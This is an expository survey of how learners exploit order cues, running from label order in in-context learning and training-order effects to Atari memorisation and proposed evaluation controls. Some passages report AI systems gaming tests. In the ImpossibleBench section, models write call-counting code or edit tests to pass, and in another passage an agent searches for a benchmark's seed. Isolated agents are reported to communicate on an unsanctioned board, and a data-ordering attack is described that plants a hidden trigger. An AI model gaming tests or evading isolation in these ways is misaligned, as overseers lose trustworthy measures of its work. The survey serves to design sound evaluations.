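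The standard deviation across orders was 2.3 points for GPT-5 nano, more than for most of the other models. Some of this variation may be randomness in the model's answers, which the experiment did not measure by repeating prompts in the same order. Li and colleagues also moved whole examples, so the results don't separate the effect of label order from the effect of text order.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that as they added examples to a prompt, up to 128, the order of the examples mattered less in simple classification but more in tasks that needed reasoning. The reasoning tasks were mathematics and questions about detective stories, and their examples included worked solutions. Chung and colleagues suggest that the models learn a procedure from these solutions, so earlier solutions affect how the models use later ones. They measured the effect with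 only five random orders, so their estimate is rough.

No published study appears to have tested alternating labels, or example order more generally, in the full-size frontier models of 2026. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and it is unclear how much of it applies to much larger ones.

### A second common label in the training sequences

The studies above tested models that already knew how to use examples. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated what kind of training data produces this ability. They trained small networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, a number. The network then had to label a ninth character.

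In most of Chan and colleagues' experiments, 90% of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the final character's class appeared three times among the eight examples. A network could exploit this by giving the most common label without looking at any characters, so they included a second class that also appeared three times. A network that guesses between the two most common labels is right half the time.

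This control kept frequency from giving away the answer, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for recency. Chan and colleagues specify how often each class appears in the training sequences but not in what order. The table shows how three blind rules would score if the order were random and if the examples of the final character's class always came last. It assumes the remaining examples are all from different classes.

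| Blind rule | No second common class, random order | Second common class, random order | Second common class, correct class last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the commonest label, guessing if tied | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Give the last label | 37.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Give the commonest label, choosing the most recent if tied | 100% | 50% | 100% |

With a random order, the last example belongs to the right class three times out of eight, so recency predicts the class less accurately than frequency. Combining the two rules doesn't help, because both common classes are equally likely to have appeared most recently. But the experimenter has to balance the labels' positions as well as their counts, because if the program that built the sequences had always put the correct class last, a network could have scored 100% using recency, even though both labels were equally frequent.

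Even in random order, the control lets a network ignore the characters and still be right half the time by choosing one of the two common labels. Guessing among all the possible labels, usually about 1,600, would almost never be right, so training can still reward this shortcut.

The final test protects better against label cues. It used two classes that the network had never seen, with four examples of each in random order. The labels 0 and 1 were assigned at random for each sequence, and the final character was equally likely to come from either class. The order and frequency of the labels therefore could not predict the answer, and any rule that ignores the characters scores 50%. After training on bursty sequences, transformers, the type of network used in language models, beat this score, which recurrent networks never did. The transformers must therefore have used the characters.

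A network that beats 50% may still rely partly on recency. Suppose it finds the right label from the examples on 60% of questions and repeats the last label on the rest. It scores 100% when the last example belongs to the correct class and 60% when it doesn't, for an average of 80%. Reporting the two scores separately, rather than only their average, would reveal the reliance on recency.

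## What a network keeps of the order in which it was trained

Chan and colleagues balanced the labels within each training sequence. The order of the sequences can also affect the weights, and that effect remains even when the network receives each test item in a separate call.

### How one example affects the next

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model this is usually the average of −ln p, the measure used to score Centaur, over the tokens that actually came next. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and every training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

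new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0. Example A has its lowest loss when the weight is 0, example B when it is 1, and each step moves the weight halfway to the current example's best value. Training on A and then B leaves the weight at 0.5, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.25. The same two examples produce different networks, and the later example has more influence.

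With ten steps on each example, the weight ends within 0.001 of the best value for whichever example came last, and the other example has almost no remaining effect. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. Large networks have enough weights to fit both examples, but training on one can still undo part of what they learned from the other.

The usual precaution is to shuffle the data before every epoch (one pass through the training set) so that no topic or answer always comes last. LeDoux estimates that even with reshuffling, most of the gradient accumulated over an epoch depended on the order, but the effects of different shuffles largely cancelled out.

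Training a network on new material can still make it forget what it learned earlier. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) again found that training skills in separate blocks harms the skill trained first, an effect it notes has been known for forty years. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on one problem at a time and found that relearning one problem could suppress the model's ability to solve others.

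The arrangement of the blocks also affects performance. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on four tasks in sequence, two of which required the opposite responses to the other two. The networks did worse when similar tasks were next to each other than when opposing tasks alternated. According to the paper, two similar tasks in a row push a network towards a narrow solution that is hard to adapt to the opposite rule.

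### Documents in a fixed cycle

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found in *Reawakening knowledge* that when a network is trained on documents that repeat in the same order, its loss on a document can start falling before that document comes round again. Forgetting alone would make the loss keep rising until then.

In one experiment, researchers took Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, and trained it further on 100 news articles in a fixed random order. The model took ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next, and went through the whole list five times. No two articles appeared in the context window together.

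Yang and colleagues measured the loss on all 100 articles after training on each one. In the second epoch, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th and then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. They call this anticipatory recovery. As a control, they kept the first article in its place and reshuffled the other 99 in every epoch. The loss on the first article then kept rising until that article returned.

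Their recovery score is the share of the forgetting that the model reverses before the document comes back:

recovery = (highest loss − loss just before the document returns) / (highest loss − loss just after its last training).

If the loss on a document is 1.0 just after training on it, rises to 2.0, and then falls to 1.4 before the document returns, the score is (2.0 − 1.4)/(2.0 − 1.0) = 60%.

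Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models with random starting weights also recovered, but less strongly. The effect depended on how well a model fitted each document before training moved to the next, and it was stronger with more steps per document. With a single step per document, models did not recover at the usual step size but recovered slightly at a larger one.

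### Prediction or similarity

The network might have learned which document comes next, so that training on document 7 prepares the weights for document 8. Alternatively, neighbouring documents might have become similar inside the network, so that training on either one helps with the other. The two explanations differ on whether training on document 8 should help with document 7. It should help little if the network has learned only which document comes next.

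Yang and colleagues took a model that had been through the cycle four times, trained it on one document and measured how much its loss fell on each of the others. The benefits were roughly symmetrical, so training on document 8 lowered the loss on document 7 about as much as training on document 7 lowered the loss on document 8. The researchers therefore favour similarity as the explanation, although they describe part of this evidence as initial.

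A small simulation suggests how the similarity could arise. In it, each document has an internal representation that changes slowly, while other weights adjust quickly to fit the current document. When document 8 arrives, the quick weights still fit document 7, so training shifts document 8's representation towards one those weights fit. Over many cycles, this pulls the representations of neighbouring documents together until the whole list forms a circle. The last-layer weights of the real model followed a similar path, circling once per epoch.

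Two further experiments suggest that neighbours matter more than timing. In one, the researchers reshuffled documents 2 to 24 of a 25-document list every epoch, and the model still recovered somewhat on document 1 as long as document 25 always came just before document 1. In the other, they kept 20 documents in a fixed order and added between 20 and 100 new ones after them in each epoch. The model recovered on documents 2 to 20, which always had the same predecessor. Counting steps could not have produced this recovery, because the length of the cycle varied.

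The fixed order also gave better scores under test-then-train evaluation, the procedure used for data streams. The table shows the average loss on each document just before the model trained on it, leaving out the first epoch.

| Model size | Fixed order | Reshuffled every epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

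For the 1-billion-parameter model, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 36% and 22% for the correct token. Yang and colleagues think this could be useful for agents that meet the same situations repeatedly. But the model had already trained on the test documents, and each test used the next one in line. As with the last-label rule, the score includes a benefit from the order. It doesn't show that the model would do better on new documents, or even on the same ones in a new order.

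### Reading the training stage from a network's activity

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity reveals when it learned something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string of letters, so that the model could not use what it already knew about them. They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, for five epochs each.

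They then asked the model what each string meant, a question it had not been trained on, and recorded its activity. On 80% of the strings, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activity values, to identify which group a string came from. They tested it on the rest. (This kind of probe is unrelated to the probe trials used with pigeons.)

| What had to be identified | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
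|---|---|
| First or last of six groups, by a probe | About 90% |
| The same, after 30 more epochs on all groups mixed | About 63% |
| First or second of two groups, by the model itself | 79.8% |
| Which of two stages included a particular question, by a probe | About 60% |
| First or last group, when all were mixed from the start | 50% |

The last row shows that the probe was not picking up an accidental difference between the strings. The average activity for the six groups also lay along one direction in the order of training. Training the model on an earlier group again moved that group to the most recent end. Longer training on a group moved it further in the same direction, so the signal reflects the amount of training as well as its timing. The researchers compared strings matched for activity strength and for the model's confidence, but neither factor fully explained the result.

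For the third row, they trained a model on two groups in sequence and then taught it to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for 79.8% of the strings left out of this extra training. The model itself can therefore access this information, not only an outside classifier.

This gives the model access to an item's place in the order, but that place is a sequence cue only if it also predicts the answer. If all the people in the first group were actors and all those in the last were politicians, a model could answer questions about their jobs using only the stage of training at which each person appeared. The block design of the EEG experiments has the same problem, except that the trace of time is in the electrode recordings rather than the weights.

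The experiment does not show that models do this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had to train the model to report the stage, and they say they can't claim that models use the signal in normal operation. Their models had at most eight billion parameters, and each training stage covered different people. When every person appeared in both stages and only the questions differed, the signal was weak, as the fourth row shows, and it disappeared after mixed training.

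Ordinary training on shuffled data leaves a much fainter trace. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the probability that the open models Pythia and OLMo gave to passages from their training data with each passage's place in training. Passages seen later in training tended to have slightly higher probabilities. The correlation was only between 0.001 and 0.1, but with up to a million passages it could not plausibly be due to chance.

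The researchers use this trace to tell whether one model derives from another. A model trained independently should show no correlation with the first model's shuffled order. The test also suggests that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data from the documented one. But a correlation of 0.1 means that the order accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranks, far too little to date a single passage. The test also requires a list of the training order, which the model doesn't have. The test therefore gives no reason to think that a model can tell when it learned a particular fact in ordinary training.

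### Benchmark files in their published order

The order can be much easier to detect when a model has trained on the same list several times. Public benchmarks are usually files of questions in a fixed order, and copies can end up in training data by accident. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use this order to find such leaks in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

The test assumes the questions are exchangeable, meaning any order was equally likely when the authors made the file. A model that has never encountered the file should then, on average, assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If a model reliably assigns the published order a higher probability, it has probably trained on the file.

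In the simplest version, the experimenter shuffles the file m times and counts how often a shuffled version is more probable than the original. The p-value, the probability of such an extreme result by chance, is

p = (number of more probable shuffles + 1)/(m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, p cannot be below 0.01, so strong evidence requires a lot of computation. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the file into sections. For each section, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version. They then test whether the average difference across sections is above zero.

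To check the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets, each appearing between one and 100 times. The method detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of leaks. The clearest case was Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which they consider borderline given the number of tests they ran.

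The test's main weakness is that many files are not exchangeable. If a file groups its questions by topic, a question about the heart is easier to predict after another question about the heart, even for a model that was not trained on the file. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, which consists of 57 files. They excluded 14 because the test flagged them for one of two models that could not have trained on them. One of those two models was older than MMLU.

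*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except one. Some of these flags may come from real leaks, but grouped questions could produce the same result. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each paragraph.

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) examines one benchmark in which neighbouring questions often concern the same textbook figure. The study repeated its test with other orders, including one based on a code computed from each item's content, and only one apparent leak in the held-out data survived. The content-based order breaks up both the published order and the groups of questions about the same figure, so it would remove a signal from either source and can't alone show which was responsible. A more informative comparison would keep the groups intact and shuffle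 their order.

A negative result is hard to interpret too. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used the test as one of three checks to find clean pairs of models and benchmarks, with a threshold of p < 0.05. Across its 14 models and four benchmarks, that threshold would flag about three clean pairs by chance, while a model that had trained on a single copy would probably pass. Looking inside the model may not help much either. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector based on internal activity that was barely better than chance when a benchmark had appeared once or twice in the training data. The file-order test also misses leaks if someone reworded the questions or shuffled the file before training.

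### Training from easy to hard

Some developers choose the training order deliberately. A curriculum usually puts easy examples before harder ones, on the theory that learning the easy ones first makes the harder ones easier to learn. The order can also become a cue to the answers if they change with the difficulty.

Suppose a program learns to moderate comments from 1,000 clear cases, 80% of them acceptable, followed by 1,000 borderline cases, 30% of them acceptable. If it always answers "acceptable", it is right 55% of the time. If it answers "acceptable" in the first half and "unacceptable" in the second, it is right 75% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) without reading any comments.

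An online learner can follow this rule by favouring the answer that has been common recently. When training stops, it is still biased towards "unacceptable" and may reject comments that are clearly fine. A more capable program could instead associate the answer with difficulty and reject any comment that looks borderline. Shuffling the test would not expose this, because the difficulty is visible in each comment.

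Animal trainers have long used a similar method called shaping, in which they reward a simple version of a behaviour and gradually require more. In the experiments described earlier, Yu and colleagues' mice learned a difficult comparison faster on lists that began with easy trials and countered the mice's habits. The risk is that a strategy learned at one stage can persist into the next, as when Fritsche and colleagues' mice kept a habit of repeating after it had stopped being useful.

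### Curricula for language models

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models to compare curricula with random order. They ranked texts by six measures of difficulty, such as the variety of words and how much a text can be compressed. Models trained on the better curricula reached the random-order model's accuracy in 18–45% fewer steps, although the 45% saving was for reaching 99.5% of that accuracy.

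When the researchers sorted a fixed set of texts strictly from easy to hard, the advantage over random order came mostly early in training and had narrowed by the end. Using a curriculum only as a warm-up before random training gave lasting gains of up to 3.5%. Some combinations of difficulty measure and schedule did no better than random order, or did worse. In the main comparisons, the researchers trained one model for each combination, so some of the best results may be luck. Some schedules also gave the model more hard texts in total, which changed the selection of data as well as its order.

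Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, keeping the texts the same and changing only their order. They sorted the texts by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. These orders made training more stable in the smallest models, but the differences were smaller at 410 million parameters. In a small model, much of the accuracy advantage of the verb-based order disappeared when the order was reversed, so grouping similar texts does not fully explain the benefit.

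When Elgaar and Amiri sorted texts by word frequency, more computer code came early in training, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late. The stage of training was therefore a cue to the source of the text, so they don't attribute the effects to difficulty alone.

Neither study shows that models used the stage as a cue. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on standard benchmarks, whose questions were not part of the curriculum, so any gains must have come from what the weights had learned, not from following the training order. *The Free-Recipe Limit* suggests that such gains will often be small. With the amount and mix of data fixed, it found that other training choices made no difference beyond noise unless the data contained conflicting examples.

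LeDoux's arithmetic experiment is a more extreme case of a better learning path. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. One fixed order sorted the examples by the remainder when the first number was divided by 99. With this order, the network built its internal solution around a wave with a frequency of 101, which is 9,973/99 rounded to a whole number. This frequency appeared with every random seed LeDoux tried, although no single example contained it.

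The network learned something from the order of its training examples that it used to solve new problems, even when those problems came in no particular order. But the benefit depended on the task and the amount of data. Sorting the examples by their answers prevented learning. In a smaller version with more of the possible problems in the training set, shuffled training also succeeded, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster.

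To tell whether a training order improved the weights or only gave the network a cue, an experimenter can freeze the weights and test new items in random order, each in a separate call. A real improvement in the weights would remain after this test removed any advantage that depended on a familiar order. Reporting results separately for easy and hard items, and for each correct answer, would help reveal a habit left over from the last stage of the curriculum.

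### Attacks that change only the order

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker who controls the training order can damage a network without altering any of its training examples. Rearranging individual examples cut one image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. Reordering whole batches lowered it only to about 79% and had almost no effect on a text classifier.

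They also planted a hidden trigger by choosing ordinary examples whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of tampered ones. The trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the network and 68% of the time without access, compared with 99% for conventional tampering. Inspecting the examples individually would not reveal such an attack.

A blog post, *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data* (2022), quotes the researchers' hypothetical example of a credit-scoring system. The developer could assemble a representative data set but start training with ten rich men and ten poor women, so that the early examples bias the result. The experiments described above used image and text classifiers.

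## Game agents that replay a fixed sequence and programs that count the tests

An agent's actions in a video game affect what it sees next, so no experimenter sets the order of events. The agent may still be able to win by using order alone. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If the game also starts the same way each time, a fixed list of moves always produces the same sequence of events. An agent that has found a winning list can replay it without looking at the screen.

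Engineers call an agent that replays a fixed sequence of actions open-loop, whereas a closed-loop agent chooses each action based on what it observes. An open-loop agent needs to track only which step it has reached, like the learner in the first section that could answer correctly using a clock.

### The Brute

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment, which researchers use to test agents on Atari games, was originally deterministic too. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a program called the Brute to show how far an agent could get by exploiting this determinism.

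The Brute stores every sequence of actions and screens it has been through in a tree, along with the points that followed. Because the game never varies, trying an action once shows exactly what it leads to. The Brute usually follows the best sequence it has found and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It can't apply what it has learned to a new situation, because it treats two histories that differ in a single step as unrelated.

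Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods. DQN trains a neural network to estimate from the screen how many points each action will lead to. Sarsa makes similar estimates from hand-designed image features. Each method played five games for 50 million frames. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes, first in the deterministic games and then with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action.

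| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored highest on Asterix and Space Invaders and lowest on the other three. In an earlier comparison with different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A high score on these games was therefore weak evidence that an agent could respond to what was on the screen.

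Finding a useful list of moves can also be quick. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search through possible moves in a deterministic version of Frogger. From some starting points, the search took 90 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer to find a list of moves that got the frog across the road and the first two rows of the river.

### Sticky actions

With sticky actions, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one with probability 0.25 at each frame. If the agent keeps requesting the new action, the average delay is 0.25/0.75, or a third of a frame. Atari games run at about 60 frames per second, so this is about six milliseconds.

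An agent that watches the screen can adjust to such delays, unlike one that replays a memorised list. If a list changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect immediately is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After one late change, the game may no longer be in the state the list was made for.

Sticky actions lowered the Brute's scores by 62–96% in four of the games. In the fifth, Freeway, it scored almost nothing even without them. DQN's scores changed by between −11% and +2%. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute was substantially affected, but Sarsa also lost 10–19% in four games. Sarsa may have relied a little on exact timing, or the games may be harder when the controls are less reliable. *Dopamine* (2018) also reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and a later method, Rainbow, although Rainbow still did better than DQN.

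The Brute was both trained and tested with sticky actions, so its low scores show that it could hardly learn without exact repetition. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone was closer to the probe tests used with animals. Networks trained in deterministic games did much worse when the researchers added mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the added randomness.

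### Random starts

Other researchers had tried to discourage memorising by varying how each game began. In one method, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps. In another, it takes over at a random point in a game that a person has played.

The game remains deterministic after the start, so the agent can memorise a separate list of actions for each starting point. If it waits between 0 and 30 steps, there are at most 31 starting points, and it may need to look at the screen only once to choose the right list. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still perform well with either kind of random start. Waiting has no effect in Freeway. Starting from human games also makes scores harder to compare, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score the full 21 points.

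| Control | Memorising that it prevents | Memorising that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random waiting time | One list for every game | A list for each waiting time |
| Random point in a human game | One list for every game | A list for each starting point |
| Sticky actions | Lists that need exact timing | Layouts, and routes that the agent can correct after a slip |

Sticky actions do not change the walls of a maze or the order of the levels, so an agent could still memorise the way through, notice when it has overshot a turning, and go back. It would use the screen to follow the route but might get lost in a new maze.

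*First return, then explore* (2020) tested its agent with both random starts and sticky actions, and noted that many papers still used random waiting times. Sticky actions are still in use, for example in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

### A household routine with one check

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found a similar weakness in ALFWorld, a set of text games about household tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. They wrote a script that searches the room in a fixed order, based on where objects usually were in the training games. At each stop, it checks only whether the object it needs is there. Once it finds the object, it carries out a fixed series of actions. The script solved all 134 games in rooms that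 were not used for training, while the benchmark's own hand-coded expert solved 90.3%.

Chen and Chen then made each action on an object fail with probability 0.3, without changing anything in the room. The script's success rate fell to 33.6%, close to the 34% (0.7³) chance that three actions in a row, such as taking, cleaning and placing a bowl, all succeed. When they added a rule to repeat any action that the game answered with "Nothing happens", the script again solved every game. Random failures can therefore expose a routine that never checks its results, but not the same routine with this rule added.

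Chen and Chen also tested language models trained on ALFWorld. The best model solved 91.8% of the games normally and 74.6% when every room description was blank. It could still have used the list of possible actions to find objects, since "take bowl" appeared there only if a bowl was present, so it had not necessarily memorised the search order. With blank descriptions and misleading actions added to the list, it solved 23.9%. Random failures alone lowered its score only to 87.3%, so testing with those alone would not have shown how little it needed the descriptions. Chen and Chen caution that agents may also fail these tests because they never encountered such changes in training.

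### Fixed games and seeds in newer benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks keep their games deterministic and rely on new games to prevent memorising. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Each game presents its levels in a fixed order. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. The foundation never includes scores on these games in its official leaderboard, and tests agents on unseen private games instead.

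Repetition can still help an agent within a private game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) gives the agent a prompt stating that every attempt at a level starts from the same state and that the same actions have the same results. After a failed attempt, the agent can replay the part that worked. According to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), restarting a level counts as an action, and the agent can't restart the whole game to get a better score.

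The scoring also makes this kind of trial and error expensive. Below a cap, the score for a level is

(human actions / agent actions)².

If a person needs 10 actions and an agent uses 41 (30 on failed attempts, one to restart and 10 on a perfect run), the agent scores (10/41)², or about 6%. The agent has to discover the winning list of actions during the test, so using it is part of the task, unlike replaying a list that someone else found.

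Many benchmarks create their worlds with a random-number generator that starts from a fixed number, called a seed. The same seed always produces the same world, so researchers can repeat a test exactly, but an agent that works out the seed can predict the rest of the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched about 200,000 possible seeds for one that matched the first round, and then made the best choice in every round. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) reports a navigation program that used a similar shortcut when there were few seeds to search. Sticky actions would not stop this if they came from the same generator, because the agent could predict them too.

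*CostBench* (2025) calculates a separate seed for each problem from one master seed. Conditions therefore vary between problems, but researchers can still reproduce them. If the agent can work out the seeds, it can predict the conditions.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that agents need deterministic environments because small failures add up over long plans. If each step works 99% of the time, a 100-step plan succeeds only 37% of the time. Repeatability also helps with research. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes a training method that returns ALFWorld to an earlier state by replaying the recorded actions. But repeatability becomes a risk when solutions are public, because a program could look them up and replay them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes plans to release 1,800 web-browsing tasks on deterministic websites, together with their seeds and worked solutions.

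*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents benefit from repetition by having them play text games with unfamiliar rules ten times. Either the game was identical each time, or details such as the characters or layout changed while the underlying rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per game when the game was identical and by 2.23 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5's rate of improvement fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the details changed. Some agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after its contents had changed, as an agent replaying a fixed sequence would. But a changed game also gives an agent more to find out, so slower improvement doesn't show that the agent had merely memorised moves.

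The step number can be useful even when the map changes every game. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained networks to find a red ball on a small grid when they could see only part of it. A network with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than a smaller one without. On new maps, a memory-free network as large as the one with memory came within 3.3 points of it once it received the step number as an input. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from counting steps rather than remembering the map. Knowing the step number helped because each game ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time.

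### Programs that count the tests

A program can also count how many times a test has called it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. Some models passed by writing code whose output depended on how many times it had been called, which can satisfy two tests that require different outputs for the same input. For GPT-5 and o3, the category that includes this method made up more than 14% of the passing cases examined on one version of the benchmark.

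If two contradictory tests came in random order, a program that relied on the count would pass only half the time. Running each test in a fresh copy of the program would reset the count. But shuffling whole tests doesn't help when both contradictory checks are inside the same test. It also doesn't prevent other shortcuts, such as writing code that recognises a particular test. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly passed by editing the tests, which would work whatever order the tests ran in.

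Shuffling also fails when a test repeats its questions. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for an untimed warm-up and the timed run. A program could store its answers during the warm-up and look them up during the timed run, even if the inputs were shuffled. Preventing this required new inputs for the timed run.

Atari games repeat the same environment, and ImpossibleBench repeats the same list of tests. A memorised list of moves assigns an action to each step of a game, and a call-counting program assigns an output to each call. An experimenter can shuffle the tests because each one makes sense on its own. The steps of a game can't be shuffled because each state results from the actions before it, so the experimenter has to change the starting point, the effects of the actions or the game itself.

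## Controls for evaluations and their weaknesses

The steps of a game have to stay in order, but in most tests the tester can rearrange the items, repeat them or present them separately. The procedure below is for such tests. It combines the controls from the cases so far and is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. State what the learner may properly use the order for.
2. Clear its context and memory between items where possible.
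3. Draw a new random order for every run.
4. Calculate what blind rules would score.
5. Repeat the test in other orders.
6. If the learner trains on some of the data, keep whole blocks together when splitting it.
7. Report how much the score varies between orders, as well as the average.

### Before the first run

Someone testing a comment moderator might specify that a verdict may depend on the comment being replied to, but not on the verdicts on unrelated comments. This rule defines what counts as a shortcut and which items have to stay together, since a reply makes no sense without the comment above it. The tester can then shuffle whole threads but not the comments within them.

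The tester should also list every record of the history that the learner can access, such as earlier items in the context window, saved files, item numbers and dates. For a model with fixed weights, making a separate call for each item removes most of these records. Ku did this even for LSAT reading questions about the same passage. Separate calls take more computation because the model must reread the passage for each question, but they prevent one answer from influencing the next.

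With agents, the tester also has to delete notes, restore files and restart programs between runs. Agents started separately may still communicate. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The tester can check for leaks by putting a different random code word in each run's files and searching the other runs' logs for it, but this catches only leaks that copy the word.

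Resetting the system before each item also removes abilities that need memory. An assistant that gradually learns a user's preferences would start each item without anything it had learned from earlier ones. To evaluate such an assistant, the tester should reset it only between sessions and count each session as one result. Ten sessions of 20 items then provide ten independent results, not 200.

For the third step, shuffling a balanced list is not enough. Suppose a list has 50 left and 50 right trials in random order, and a learner finds out the correct side after each trial. The learner could average 55.8% correct by always choosing the side that has come up less often so far. Tossing a coin for each trial instead lowers this average to 50%. If the items have fixed answers, the tester can toss a coin to choose the answer and then draw an item with that answer from a larger pool.

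Restricting which lists can be used gives a learner more information about upcoming trials. Jadoul and colleagues point out that a learner that tracks regularities could rule out every list that breaks Gellermann's rules. Only 44 of the 1,024 possible ten-trial lists would remain.

The tester should save the random seed so that others can repeat the run, but keep it where an agent can't read it.

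### Blind rules and a corrected score

The rules below cover the main patterns in the earlier cases.

| Blind rule | Pattern that it exploits | Score in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | Uneven answer key | 48% on four-option questions written by Llama-3.1-8B |
| Repeat the last correct answer | Long runs | 85% on Electricity |
| Give the opposite of the last correct answer | Frequent alternation | 57% on lists that force a change after three trials |
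| Give the least-used answer so far | Balanced totals | 65% on ten balanced trials |
| Answer by trial number | Blocks and trends | 75% on comments sorted from clear to borderline |

The tester should give each rule only the information that the learner has. A model that receives every item in a separate call can't follow the rule "repeat the last answer", so a high score for that rule is no reason to doubt the model's result.

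If a tester tries many rules, one may do well by luck. On 20 coin-toss trials, a single rule has a 6% chance of scoring at least 70%. With five unrelated rules, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. The tester should therefore choose the best rule on practice lists from the same generator and score it on new lists. Hammoud and colleagues similarly used separate data to choose how many past labels their blind classifier would consider.

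Suppose a learner scores 78% on a two-choice test and the best blind rule scores 57%. The rule leaves 43 points to gain, and the learner has gained 21 of them:

(78 − 57)/(100 − 57) = 21/43 ≈ 49%.

With a baseline of 50%, the result would be 28/50 = 56%. The formula is the same as for kappa-temporal, except that it uses the best blind rule instead of the last-label rule.

Both figures estimate the share of trials on which the learner knows the answer. The 49% is right if the learner follows the blind rule whenever it doesn't know, and the 56% is right if it ignores the order and guesses instead. Both cases fit the score of 78%, but a coin-toss list can distinguish them. The first learner would fall to 0.49 + 0.51/2, or about 74%, while the second would stay at 78%. With fewer than about 1,100 trials in each order, that difference would be smaller than its 95% margin of error.

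The correction can be badly wrong when a learner uses both the order and what it perceives. On the days when the correct side tended to repeat, Fritsche and colleagues' mice scored 79.7% and the blind rule scored 80%. The mice's corrected score would be about −1.5%, although they were nearly perfect on the clearest patches.

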